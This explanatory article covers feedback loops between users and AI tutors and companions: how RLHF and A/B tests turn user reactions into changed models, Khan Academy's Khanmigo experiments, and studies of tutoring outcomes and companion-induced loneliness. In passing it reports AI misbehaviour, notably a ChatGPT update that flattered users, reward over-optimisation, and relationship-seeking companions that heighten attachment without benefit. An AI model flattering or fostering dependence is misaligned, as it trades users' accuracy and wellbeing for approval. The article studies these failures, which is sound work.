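# Two-way feedback between people and AI tutors or companions: building the loop, and judging whether it makes users more aware and systems safer

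## What the loop is and how feedback changes a model

In a two-way feedback loop between people and an AI system, people's reactions change the system, and the changed system then alters what people know, believe, want or do. The loop matters most where people talk to a system often and act on what it tells them, as they do with AI tutors and AI companions. An AI tutor is a conversational system meant to help someone learn, and it should be judged by what the learner can do afterwards without it. An AI companion is a conversational system that people use for company, emotional support or role-play. Both usually run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict which words come next.

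Developers of AI tutors and companions collect two kinds of feedback from users. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a thumbs-up, a rating, a written correction or a report. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer interprets as a judgement, such as continuing to chat, asking for a new answer or coming back the next day. Developers hope to use this feedback to make systems more useful and safer, and perhaps to give users a better understanding of the system they are using, but collecting it guarantees neither result.

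In an invented example, a fourteen-year-old is solving 2(x + 3) = 14. She expands the bracket as 2x + 3, gets x = 5.5, and asks an AI maths tutor what went wrong. The tutor writes out the whole solution, explaining that the 2 multiplies both terms, so 2x + 6 = 14 and x = 4. She copies it down, presses thumbs-up and goes on to the next problem. The tutor could instead have asked her what the 2 in front of the bracket applies to, and waited for her answer. She might well have found that annoying at nine in the evening and pressed thumbs-down, or nothing.

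The developer receives a short record containing her question, the answer and one positive mark. It does not show whether she could solve 3(x − 1) = 12 on her own the next morning. Suppose the developer receives thousands of similar records, most of which favour full solutions over hints, and adjusts the tutor to match. Next term's students then get full solutions more often. Some come to expect them and mark down anything that makes them wait, and their marks go into the next adjustment. This can happen even when everyone behaves reasonably. If the developer had also tested students a week later, it would have had a different record and might have adjusted the tutor towards hints.

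### Three routes from a reaction to a changed system

A user's reaction can change their own conversations, the prompts and product around the model, or the model itself. These changes differ in how many people they affect and how easily the developer can undo them.

Feedback within a conversation takes effect immediately. If a user types "just give me a hint", her request becomes part of the text from which the model computes every later reply. The model itself doesn't change, and the request doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the product has a memory, which is a store of notes about each user that the software adds to later chats. Feedback of this kind affects only the person who gives it, but it can still serve that person badly. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because the model had begun to flatter people. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's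 account of the episode, reports that user memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

Changes to the system prompt or the product reach every user. Many chat products put a system prompt, a set of standing written instructions, before each conversation. A tutoring company that reads its complaints could add a line telling the model to offer one hint before any solution. It could also redesign the buttons or bring back an older model. These changes take effect quickly, and the company can reverse them, for example by deleting the added line. In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI finished rolling out the update to its GPT-4o model on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to soften the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring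 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users' reactions can also determine which of two finished models a company releases, even if no model is ever trained on those reactions. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version, and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and their patterns of use.

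Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each possible answer is, so it alters every conversation, including those of people who never gave feedback. The developer can't identify the change by reading it, as it could with a line in a system prompt, and has to test for it instead. The dependable remedy is to return to an earlier version. OpenAI's withdrawn update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so that episode involved all three routes. Companion-style products also use the training route. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a model for chatbot characters between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after the model had gone live.

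### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The best-known way to train a model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The reward is obvious in chess, but nobody can write down a rule for scoring how good an explanation of brackets is, so RLHF learns the rule from people's choices.

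Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the modern form of the method on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. A second neural network learned to predict their picks, and its predictions served as the reward. The predictor was needed because a game-playing program practises for hundreds or thousands of hours, far more than people could score. With it, people judged less than 1% of the program's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

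In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI then trained the first ChatGPT in much the same way. The method has three steps.

**Example answers.** A raw language model does little more than continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a raw Llama model was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It wrote "George W. Bush" and then ran on into internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. To teach such a model to answer users, developers train it to imitate example replies written by people. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. For a tutor, each example would pair a student's mistake with the reply a good teacher would give.

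**Paired comparisons and a reward model.** Picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. InstructGPT's paid raters, whom Ouyang and colleagues call labellers, ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each sitting yielded a good deal of data. The pairs train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. What ties that number to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise results into scores:

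P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 95% if it is 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts each player's chance of winning. Because only differences matter, adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 4 can be interpreted only by comparing it with another reward.

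To fit the scores, the training program takes each pair of answers, computes the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, and adjusts the model to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability, called the loss. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scored one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored one point lower, in which case the correction is stronger.

If a reward model trained this way scores the full solution to the bracket problem one point above the hint, it predicts that people will choose the full solution 73% of the time. That gap could be the same whether all raters lean mildly towards full solutions, or most want the answer and a firm minority want to work it out for themselves. Lambert warns that low agreement among raters may hide real differences between users, which the reward model averages. Such disagreement is common. InstructGPT's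 labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons (the match with the figure above is a coincidence).

**Reinforcement learning.** In this step no person judges anything. The model in training, which the field calls the policy because it acts as a rule giving each possible answer a probability, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here, without any human labels. Left to itself this process would chase the score wherever it led, so the training objective includes a brake:

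average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The "distance" is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. For each answer the new model writes, the program takes the logarithm of the answer's probability under the new model, subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, and averages the results. An answer that has become ten times as likely as before contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The number β (beta) sets how heavily this distance counts against reward, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. Developers use the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people value. Training too hard on it raises the score while the quality of the answers falls, a failure known as over-optimisation. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty in 2026.

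The choice of β can strongly affect how a tutor behaves. Lambert's textbook gives the exact solution to the objective. The best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In a simplified case, a tutor has only two possible replies to the bracket question, the full solution and the hint. The starting model gives each of them half the time, and the reward model scores the full solution one point higher. With β at 1, the trained tutor gives the full solution 73% of the time, the same share of the time that raters preferred it. With β at 0.5, it does so 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 99.995% of the time, and a student sees the hint about once in 22,000 tries.

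In that example, the reward model predicted the raters' choices correctly, but training still turned a moderate majority into near-uniform treatment of every student, including those who would have chosen the hint. The numbers are only illustrative, because real tutors have far more than two possible replies and real training stops short of the exact optimum. Even so, a smaller β makes the trained model favor the majority's preference more strongly over everyone else's.

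Because the formula multiplies the starting probabilities, the result depends heavily on the example answers. If the starting model offered hints only 1% of the time, and raters preferred hints by the same one-point gap, training with β at 1 would raise the share of hints to just under 3%. A company that wants a patient tutor must therefore first train the model on examples of patient tutoring.

The method worked well by its own measure. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, liked InstructGPT about as much. On tasks where answers should draw only on the supplied text, such as summaries, the InstructGPT models invented material 21% of the time,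 against 41% for GPT-3. This last result matters more for a tutor than the preference results, because a rater can check for invented material against the text.

RLHF is now one of several training stages, and a model's reward usually has several parts. OpenAI says its ChatGPT training includes signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules of behaviour, and for whether users like them. The weight on each signal shapes the model. A program can check a maths tutor's answer that x = 4, and developers increasingly train on such automatic checks, but no program can confirm from the text of an explanation that the student understood it.

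### Paid raters and users

The human feedback in RLHF has mostly come from people doing it as a job. Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, as Lambert notes, though other models now supply some of the judgments and the exact mix at leading companies is not public. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, gave them detailed instructions for each task, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These labellers had to infer from the prompt alone what a stranger wanted, and they skipped prompts whose purpose was too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller's reading of a prompt may differ from what its writer meant, and that the finished model reflects the preferences of a particular group, chiefly their labellers and researchers, rather than human values at large.

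When raters work from instructions, the developer has the advantage of deciding what counts as good. During training, InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since the team cared most about those. A tutoring company could likewise tell its raters to prefer the reply that leaves the student a step to do, but raters might not follow that instruction. Lambert lists among the field's open questions whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether preferences gathered in a workplace carry over to the people who later use the product.

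Users know what their prompts mean because they wrote them. But nobody tells them how to rate answers, they have a stake in the conversation, and they are often poorly placed to check the answer. The student asked about the bracket because she did not know the rule. If the tutor had explained the wrong rule clearly and warmly, she might still have pressed thumbs-up, while a rater with an answer key would have caught the mistake. Lambert relates a question inspired by John Schulman, an InstructGPT co-author, about whether the person who judges the answers should be the person who wrote the prompt. The worry is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. A paid project can give the two jobs to different people, but when feedback comes from a live product, the user does both.

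Raters and users also produce different kinds of data. Raters compare several answers to the same prompt, as the Bradley-Terry formula requires, while a user's thumbs-up applies to a single answer. Some products do ask users to choose between two answers, but Lambert reproduces a pair from ChatGPT so similar that the choice can provide little information. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures and train on the one the user picks, while other developers use such choices only to compare versions of a model.

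An AI tutor can be trained on feedback from raters or from students, but both groups judge a lesson with incomplete information. The rater never sees the student again, and the student rates the lesson before taking the test.

### Alignment in two directions

The standard RLHF training objective also leaves out how a model's answers change its users. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the learner faces next, as a move changes the board in a game. In standard RLHF, as Lambert explains, the prompts come from a fixed collection, and one prompt with one answer counts as a complete episode. The objective also treats an answer's value as fixed, although people's preferences change with experience. It therefore doesn't account for a student who comes to expect full solutions. Her new expectations affect the model only if someone collects new feedback and trains on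 it.

*Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that alignment research should take this second half of the loop seriously. Alignment means getting AI systems to act on the goals and values of the people they serve, and most work on it treats those goals and values as fixed. The paper's Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment framework has two directions. "Aligning AI to humans" covers how people's specifications train, steer and customise a system, so it includes all three routes above. "Aligning humans to AI" covers how people adapt in thought and behaviour, and how to help them understand, criticise and work with AI systems.

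The framework grew out of a review of more than 400 papers from human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), the longer version, dates most of them between January 2019 and January 2024. It also sorts the things a system might align with, which is useful for judging feedback. Aligning with someone's revealed preferences means doing what their behaviour shows they prefer, while aligning with their interests means doing what is objectively best for them. Shen and colleagues note that people can prefer things that harm them, and that preferences adapt to circumstances, which makes them an unreliable guide to what people really want. A student's thumbs-up on a full solution is evidence of a revealed preference, but parents and schools pay for a tutor hoping it will serve the student's interests.

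Shen and colleagues use the phrase "aligning humans to AI" mainly to mean supporting people as they adjust to a new technology. But a feedback loop changes its users whether or not anyone has planned to support them. One student learns to check the tutor's algebra, while another stops attempting algebra. Both have adapted, but only the first is better off. The framework gives researchers terms to describe this difference, but it can't be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

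Shen and colleagues call their framework conceptual. Their review organises other people's studies and does not test whether a tutor or companion built around two-way feedback teaches more or harms less. The NeurIPS version finds little research on long-term interaction or on mutual understanding between people and AI, and evidence about loops would have to come from these two areas. It would need to show, within the same product, that people's feedback changed the system in a known way and that the people who then used the changed system could do or understand something they could not before.

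## Choosing what the loop should improve

Before the developer of a tutor or companion can make good use of feedback, it has to decide what would count as an improvement. Three possible goals are approval, engagement and benefit. Approval means that users like the answers. Engagement is how much people use the product, including how many messages they send, how long they stay and whether they return the next day. Benefit means that people end up better off by some standard that still applies after they close the app, such as a student solving equations unaided or a companion's user feeling less lonely.

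Developers can measure approval within seconds and engagement within days, both from the product's logs. Benefit may take weeks to appear, and it appears outside the product, such as in an exam or a friendship. Developers are therefore tempted to use the quicker measures as a substitute for benefit, as Meta did when it trained its companion characters for engagement. There is some reason to do this, since students can't learn from a tutor they don't use.

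The best reply to the same student can differ depending on which of the three targets the loop is meant to improve. A hint would keep the fourteen-year-old with the bracket problem talking for longer than the full solution she approved of, so it would score higher on engagement. A confusing explanation that she had to ask about three times would also score higher on engagement, though it would probably teach her very little.

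Developers can't safely conclude that a tutor helps just because its heavy users do well. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a trial of an AI tutor for GCSE science, the courses that pupils in England finish at sixteen. Among pupils with the tutor, each extra question answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test, after adjusting for earlier attainment. However, the pupils chose how many questions to answer, and keen pupils may both practise more and score higher. The paper warns that the figure can't show that answering more questions raises marks.

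### How Khan Academy tests its tutor

Khan Academy, a non-profit that runs online lessons and practice exercises, has tried to measure benefit quickly enough to guide week-by-week changes. It launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. Its post *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor* (2026) describes about 20 product tests between October 2025 and April 2026, covering more than 15 million separate tutoring conversations. The conference paper promised in the post, *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026), gives exact definitions and margins of error, and reports more than 40 experiments in five months.

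The tests changed Khanmigo's prompts, the information it received about each student and the software around it. Some swapped one OpenAI model for another. None of the published tests retrained a model, so Khan Academy could reverse any of these changes by switching a setting back.

The main measure is next-item correctness. When a student gets help from Khanmigo on one problem and then tries another in the same exercise and session without further help, it records whether she gets the new one right. For the student with the bracket problem, it would record whether she could then solve 3(x − 1) = 12 by herself. This comes much closer to measuring benefit than a thumbs-up does, but it leaves out students who give up or ask for help again. If a change to the tutor made weaker students more likely to do either, next-item correctness could rise without anyone having learned more.

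Udeshi and colleagues also measure cognitive engagement, which has little to do with the amount of use. A student who types "what's the answer" ten times is passive, while one who explains why she multiplied both terms is engaged. A language model classifies students' messages as engaged or not. Checked against the judgments of human teaching experts, it misses 17% of the engaged messages and wrongly counts 8% of the others as engaged. Khan Academy uses the measure because earlier research found that deeper engagement predicts more learning, but it doesn't measure learning directly.

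A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse while another improves. Khan Academy tracked how often the tutor gave away an answer before the student had submitted one, how often it made mathematical errors, and how many turns each conversation took. Response time, next-item correctness and cognitive engagement were each the goal in some tests and a guardrail in others. The conference paper is more lenient about errors and given-away answers, classing them as secondary metrics, which may get slightly worse if a primary one improves. It keeps the word "guardrail" for signs that an experiment has broken, such as server errors. The detector for mathematical errors misses 41% of those that human experts find. Udeshi and colleagues correct their estimates for such mistakes, but a finding that math accuracy held steady is weaker evidence from this detector than it would be from a good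 one.

These A/B tests usually randomize by conversation rather than by user, and the software estimates the probability that the new version is better, labeled the "chance to win". Khan Academy ships a change if that probability exceeds 0.95 and no guardrail metric has worsened. This rule ignores the size of the gain, so a tiny one will pass if the test is large enough. If the analysis assumes nothing beforehand about the effect, about one in twenty changes that do nothing will also exceed 0.95.

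Another limit is that Khan Academy randomly assigns a version to each conversation, so the same student may get version A on Monday and version B on Tuesday. This provides more data points from the same number of students, but because nobody uses one version consistently, most of these tests couldn't detect an effect that builds up over a term, such as a growing habit of asking for help before trying.

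### What the tests found

Next-item correctness rose by 3.4% across 608,000 threads when Khan Academy gave its tutor a summary of the student's recent attempts. It rose by 2.7% across 1.36 million threads when the tutor received information on which prerequisite skills the student had not mastered and offered a short review before the harder problem. Khan Academy estimates a 97.5% chance that the first change helps and a 98.5% chance that the second does.

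Khan Academy's post opens with a "six-percentage-point improvement" but doesn't show the calculation. The figure is most likely the sum of the two gains, 6.1. If so, it is too high. The two changes were tested separately, and both gave the tutor information about what the student already knew, so the second may add less once the first is in place. The gains are also probably relative percentages rather than percentage points. Udeshi and colleagues use relative figures elsewhere (they report that one change cut given-away answers by 96.66%, which is very unlikely to mean percentage points). If 60% of students had previously got the next problem right, relative gains of 3.4% and 2.7% together would raise that to about 64%, which is less than four points higher.

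Udeshi and colleagues give the first gain as 3.37% ± 3.79%, a range that includes zero, and the second as 2.74% ± 2.46%, which barely excludes it. The first result can still pass the shipping rule because a 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, while the rule allows a 5% chance that the change made things worse. They also report a cumulative improvement of 10% in next-item correctness and 14% in cognitive engagement, again without showing how they combined the results. Khan Academy could measure the cumulative improvement directly by running the October and April tutors side by side.

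Adding examples of different problem types to the prompt had no effect. More relevant links to further lessons produced no significant change in next-item correctness, but Khan Academy kept them because they did no harm and made replies slightly faster. Supplying the full log of the current session had no measurable effect at first. The team then rewrote the log as plain text and extended it to cover the previous 24 hours, and cognitive engagement rose by 5.09%, though the original goal was to improve next-item correctness.

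The measures also diverge in the conference paper's results. A dash in the table means that Udeshi and colleagues list no significant change. The "maths checker" is a separate program that verifies calculations before Khanmigo replies.

| Change | Next-item correctness | Cognitive engagement | Turns per conversation | Answers given away early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add recent attempts | +3.4% ± 3.8% | – | +2.5% ± 2.7% | – |
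| Add gaps in prerequisites | +2.7% ± 2.5% | – | – | – |
| Restrict the maths checker's advice | – | −18.1% ± 7.5% | +7.7% ± 2.3% | −85.5% ± 5.6% |
| Newer model for the maths checker | +3.4% ± 3.4% | +19.3% ± 12.1% | −3.5% ± 1.8% | – |
| Newer model for the tutor's replies | – | – | +9.9% ± 2.1% | −96.7% ± 4.7% |

Restricting the maths checker's advice made conversations longer and less thoughtful. The tutor gave away far fewer answers, and students seem to have spent the extra turns asking for them. A developer judging the change by turns per conversation would have counted it as a success. Putting a newer model in the maths checker led to fewer turns and more thinking. Udeshi and colleagues concluded that the restricted version was working more as they intended, despite the 18% drop in thinking. Khan Academy's post describes what looks like the same change and reports that it halved given-away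 answers, but does not mention the drop.

Some gains also fade because students adapt. Udeshi and colleagues found that when a change makes the tutor better at withholding answers, students soon discover new ways to coax answers out of it, and the product loses part of the improvement. This is an example of the two-way loop in a deployed tutor, so a test lasting one or two weeks will tend to overstate the gain.

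### From the next problem to a later exam

Next-item correctness measures whether a student can use a skill minutes after getting help with it. Parents and schools care whether she still has that skill weeks later, and the two results can differ a good deal. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) mentions a small companion experiment in which AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but the effects on a short test a week later were positive but small and imprecise. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a different short-term measure. Practice organised around mastery got more students to three correct answers in a row, but didn't by itself improve delayed learning.

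A tutor can raise practice scores while harming learning, as Bastani and colleagues showed in a randomised experiment with high-school maths students (*PNAS*, 2025). Oreopoulos and Low summarise that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. Anyone judging by practice scores would have chosen the version that harmed learning. A second version, restricted to giving hints, avoided the harm. But as Asher, Cao and Carvalho point out in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), students who used it learned no more than classmates who practised with a textbook and notes. Comparing only the two chatbots would have made the hint version look like a clear educational success.

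The same problem affects Khan Academy's product tests, which compare one version of Khanmigo with another. To find out whether the program helps at all, Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In each school, they randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, many of which included other practice software. The program raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Earlier research would predict a similar gain from Khan Academy practice with no AI tutor.

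Nearly all the students tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the organisation's founder, emphasises the estimated effect of a full year of active participation, 0.14 standard deviations. That is a fair estimate of what the program does for students who keep at it, but it combines the effect of the tutor with that of all the practice around it.

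The trial's second year overlapped with the product tests, and the two sets of results are compatible. Product tests measure what happens after students open the tutor, and according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, only around 15% of students with access do. A 3% improvement for that minority would hardly show up in a whole grade's exam scores. Engagement therefore deserves some of a developer's attention, because students have to use the tutor to benefit from it, but it becomes dangerous when the developer treats it as the goal.

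Approval is less closely tied to learning than its defenders or critics might expect. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,235 student code submissions from an introductory programming course at Berkeley. When a submission failed a test, an AI tutor commented on it. The autumn 2024 and autumn 2025 tutors used the same model, but the 2025 tutor first matched the student's code against a list of common misconceptions. For each comment, a language model judged how much of the advice the student used in her next edit, and how much of that she applied correctly.

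In 2025, students who used a tutor's advice applied it correctly 79% of the time when the tutor had revealed the answer, and 53% of the time when it hadn't. Niousha and colleagues suggest that students were copying. A developer who trained a tutor to maximise this success rate would be training it to give away answers.

The students' own ratings, available for about 38% of submissions, support a different conclusion. Students were more likely to call a comment helpful if they had used more of it and applied it correctly. They showed no significant preference for comments that revealed the answer. Most measures of teaching quality had little relation to the ratings, and all the measures together predicted the ratings only marginally better than no information. The comparison between tutors is even weaker evidence, because it involves different students in different years and nobody tested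 what either group had learned.

Learners sometimes prefer the feedback that helps them more, even when researchers expect otherwise. Asher and colleagues randomly assigned 400 American adults to four kinds of feedback on maths problems. One group had to work through each mistake with an AI tutor that asked leading questions and withheld the answer. The researchers predicted that this would take much longer than reading a written explanation, feel more burdensome and teach no more. It did take nearly twice as long, but this group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who read explanations on test questions like the ones they had practised. They also found the session more interesting and less frustrating. The test came at the end of the same session, and paid adults may be more patient than teenagers with homework. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a tutor has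 to choose between being liked and being useful. The student with the bracket problem might enjoy a series of questions that gets her to the answer, even if she would resent a hint that leaves her stuck.

### Why companions are harder to judge

A tutor can check whether a student has learned something by setting another problem, but a companion has no equivalent test. If a lonely person ends a conversation in a better mood, the developer can't tell whether the mood will last, or whether the conversation replaced a call to a friend. To find out, the developer would have to ask the person weeks later about a life that mostly happens outside the product, and compare the answer with how that person would have fared otherwise. There is also no single outcome that counts as success for every user, because some want practice at talking to people and others want to be entertained by a fictional character,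 such as a vampire.

Immediate relief is the easiest effect to demonstrate. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. The measured benefit therefore depends on what the companion is compared with, and a company's logs don't record what users would otherwise have done.

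The best evidence on longer use comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one language model that differed in how strongly each encouraged a relationship with the user. They did this with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal calculations while it writes. Adding the full pattern made the model warm, chatty and prone to claiming feelings, subtracting it made the model formal and distant, and intermediate amounts gave intermediate behaviour. The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and the team followed up a month later.

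After the first conversation, participants rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions significantly more helpful. The warm versions also made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and over the month that sadness grew while their sense that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern psychologists also see in addiction, where people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

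In this experiment, the choice of target would have determined which model a developer picked. A developer running an A/B test on first impressions would have picked a relationship-seeking model by a clear margin. One measuring whether people wanted more AI companionship would have picked it too, since that desire increased. But four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the kind of short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will later like relationship-seeking behaviour. Even at first, people preferred moderate warmth to either extreme, so a developer following approval would probably choose a moderate level, which is also where attachment peaked.

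The trial can't show how much people would have chosen to talk, because the researchers set how often they did. Most participants were also not habitual companion users. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Four weeks may also be too short for a slow benefit or harm to appear.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, studies habitual users through a survey of 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters. Of these, 237 also shared their chat histories. People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being overall. Those who mainly sought companionship reported lower well-being, and this association was stronger among those who used the chatbots intensively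 or disclosed a lot about themselves.

This is a correlation, and the cause could run either way. Loneliness may lead people to use companions, and in the survey, people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), therefore goes further than the data. But the finding matters to developers regardless of the cause, because a company that treated long, intimate conversations as evidence of success would count some of its unhappiest users as successes.

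Asking users what they want from a companion doesn't solve the problem either. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. A developer that relied on users' stated main reason would classify many of these people as seeking entertainment, and might never check whether they were lonely.

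One way to measure benefit is to take the product away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, and the difference remained two weeks after participants resumed using AI. They also met more people in person during the break. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to the AI. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical work, so the result doesn't show what would happen to someone who gave up an AI companion.

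A test comparing two versions of ChatGPT could not have found this effect, because everyone in the test keeps using ChatGPT. A companion company could run a similar experiment by asking a random group of willing users to take a two-week break, then surveying them again two weeks after it ends. This takes about a month, far longer than counting thumbs-up, and the company would have to be willing to learn that some of its users were better off without its product.

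## Collecting feedback from learners, users and experts

A delayed test or a two-week break can show a developer whether a product helps people, but not which replies to change. For that, the developer needs judgements of particular replies. Users supply some of these by pressing buttons, writing corrections in the chat, or continuing the conversation. Paid raters and expert teachers supply others, but cost more.

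### Buttons and forms

A thumbs-up takes the user a second and costs the developer almost nothing, but it records only general approval unless the developer tells users what to judge. For example, Khan Academy's help page *How do I leave feedback about Khanmigo?* asks for a thumbs-up when a message was useful, accurate or kind, or prompted the student to do the work herself. It asks for a thumbs-down when a message was unhelpful, wrong or unsafe, or gave her the answer instead of helping her find it.

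Under these instructions, the student with the bracket problem should have pressed thumbs-down on the full solution, even though she liked it. Khan Academy asks her to judge the teaching as well as her own comfort, which brings the button closer to measuring benefit. But this works only if she has read the help page and is willing to mark down a reply that got her homework done. A kind, accurate message that gives away the answer also deserves both a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, so a single press doesn't show her reason. Khan Academy offers a short form for more detailed comments, but students have to take the time to fill it in.

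Many users won't give feedback when asked. In a British tutoring trial described below, only 27 of 165 students answered a short survey about the help they had received. They rated live tutoring 3.9 out of 5 on average and written hints 3.6. With so few answers, the researchers could put only a 75% probability on tutoring having the higher true rating. The other 138 students may include those who liked the product least. Collecting more ratings from the minority who respond wouldn't fix that, and Meta found further biases both in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and in signals based on whether users continue a conversation.

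### Corrections in ordinary conversation

Users also judge an AI's reply in what they write next. A user who types "no, I meant the other equation" wants a better reply and probably isn't thinking about the developer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such remarks in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with 25 language models. One of the three researchers read 300 conversations and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the 223 that remained, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in all. Users repeated or rephrased their request 37 times, asked for a missing clarification 24 times, explained an error 18 times, pointed out an error without explaining it 13 times, and praised the model 9 times.

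Three other teams made similar counts in *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They worked mainly with WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models.

| Team | Material | Contained feedback | Praise or satisfaction |
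|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 223 LMSYS conversations, read by a person | 35% of conversations | 9 of 101 instances |
| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 WildChat conversations, classified by GPT-4 | 12.8% of conversations | 3.7% of conversations |
| Liu and colleagues | 108 conversations from both collections, read by people | 98% of user messages from the fifth onward | Rare |
| Jin and colleagues | Over a million WildChat conversations, classified by GPT-4o | 26.5% of user messages | 1.25% of user messages |

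The rates differ so much partly because the teams define feedback differently. Liu and colleagues count a request to label a graph's axis as feedback on the unlabeled graph. Shi and colleagues look for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a complaint about an error or a demand for a revision. (Even their 12.8% is slightly high, because it double-counts conversations with both satisfied and dissatisfied remarks.) But all four teams found far more complaints than praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this is because correcting the model helps users get what they want, while thanking it doesn't.

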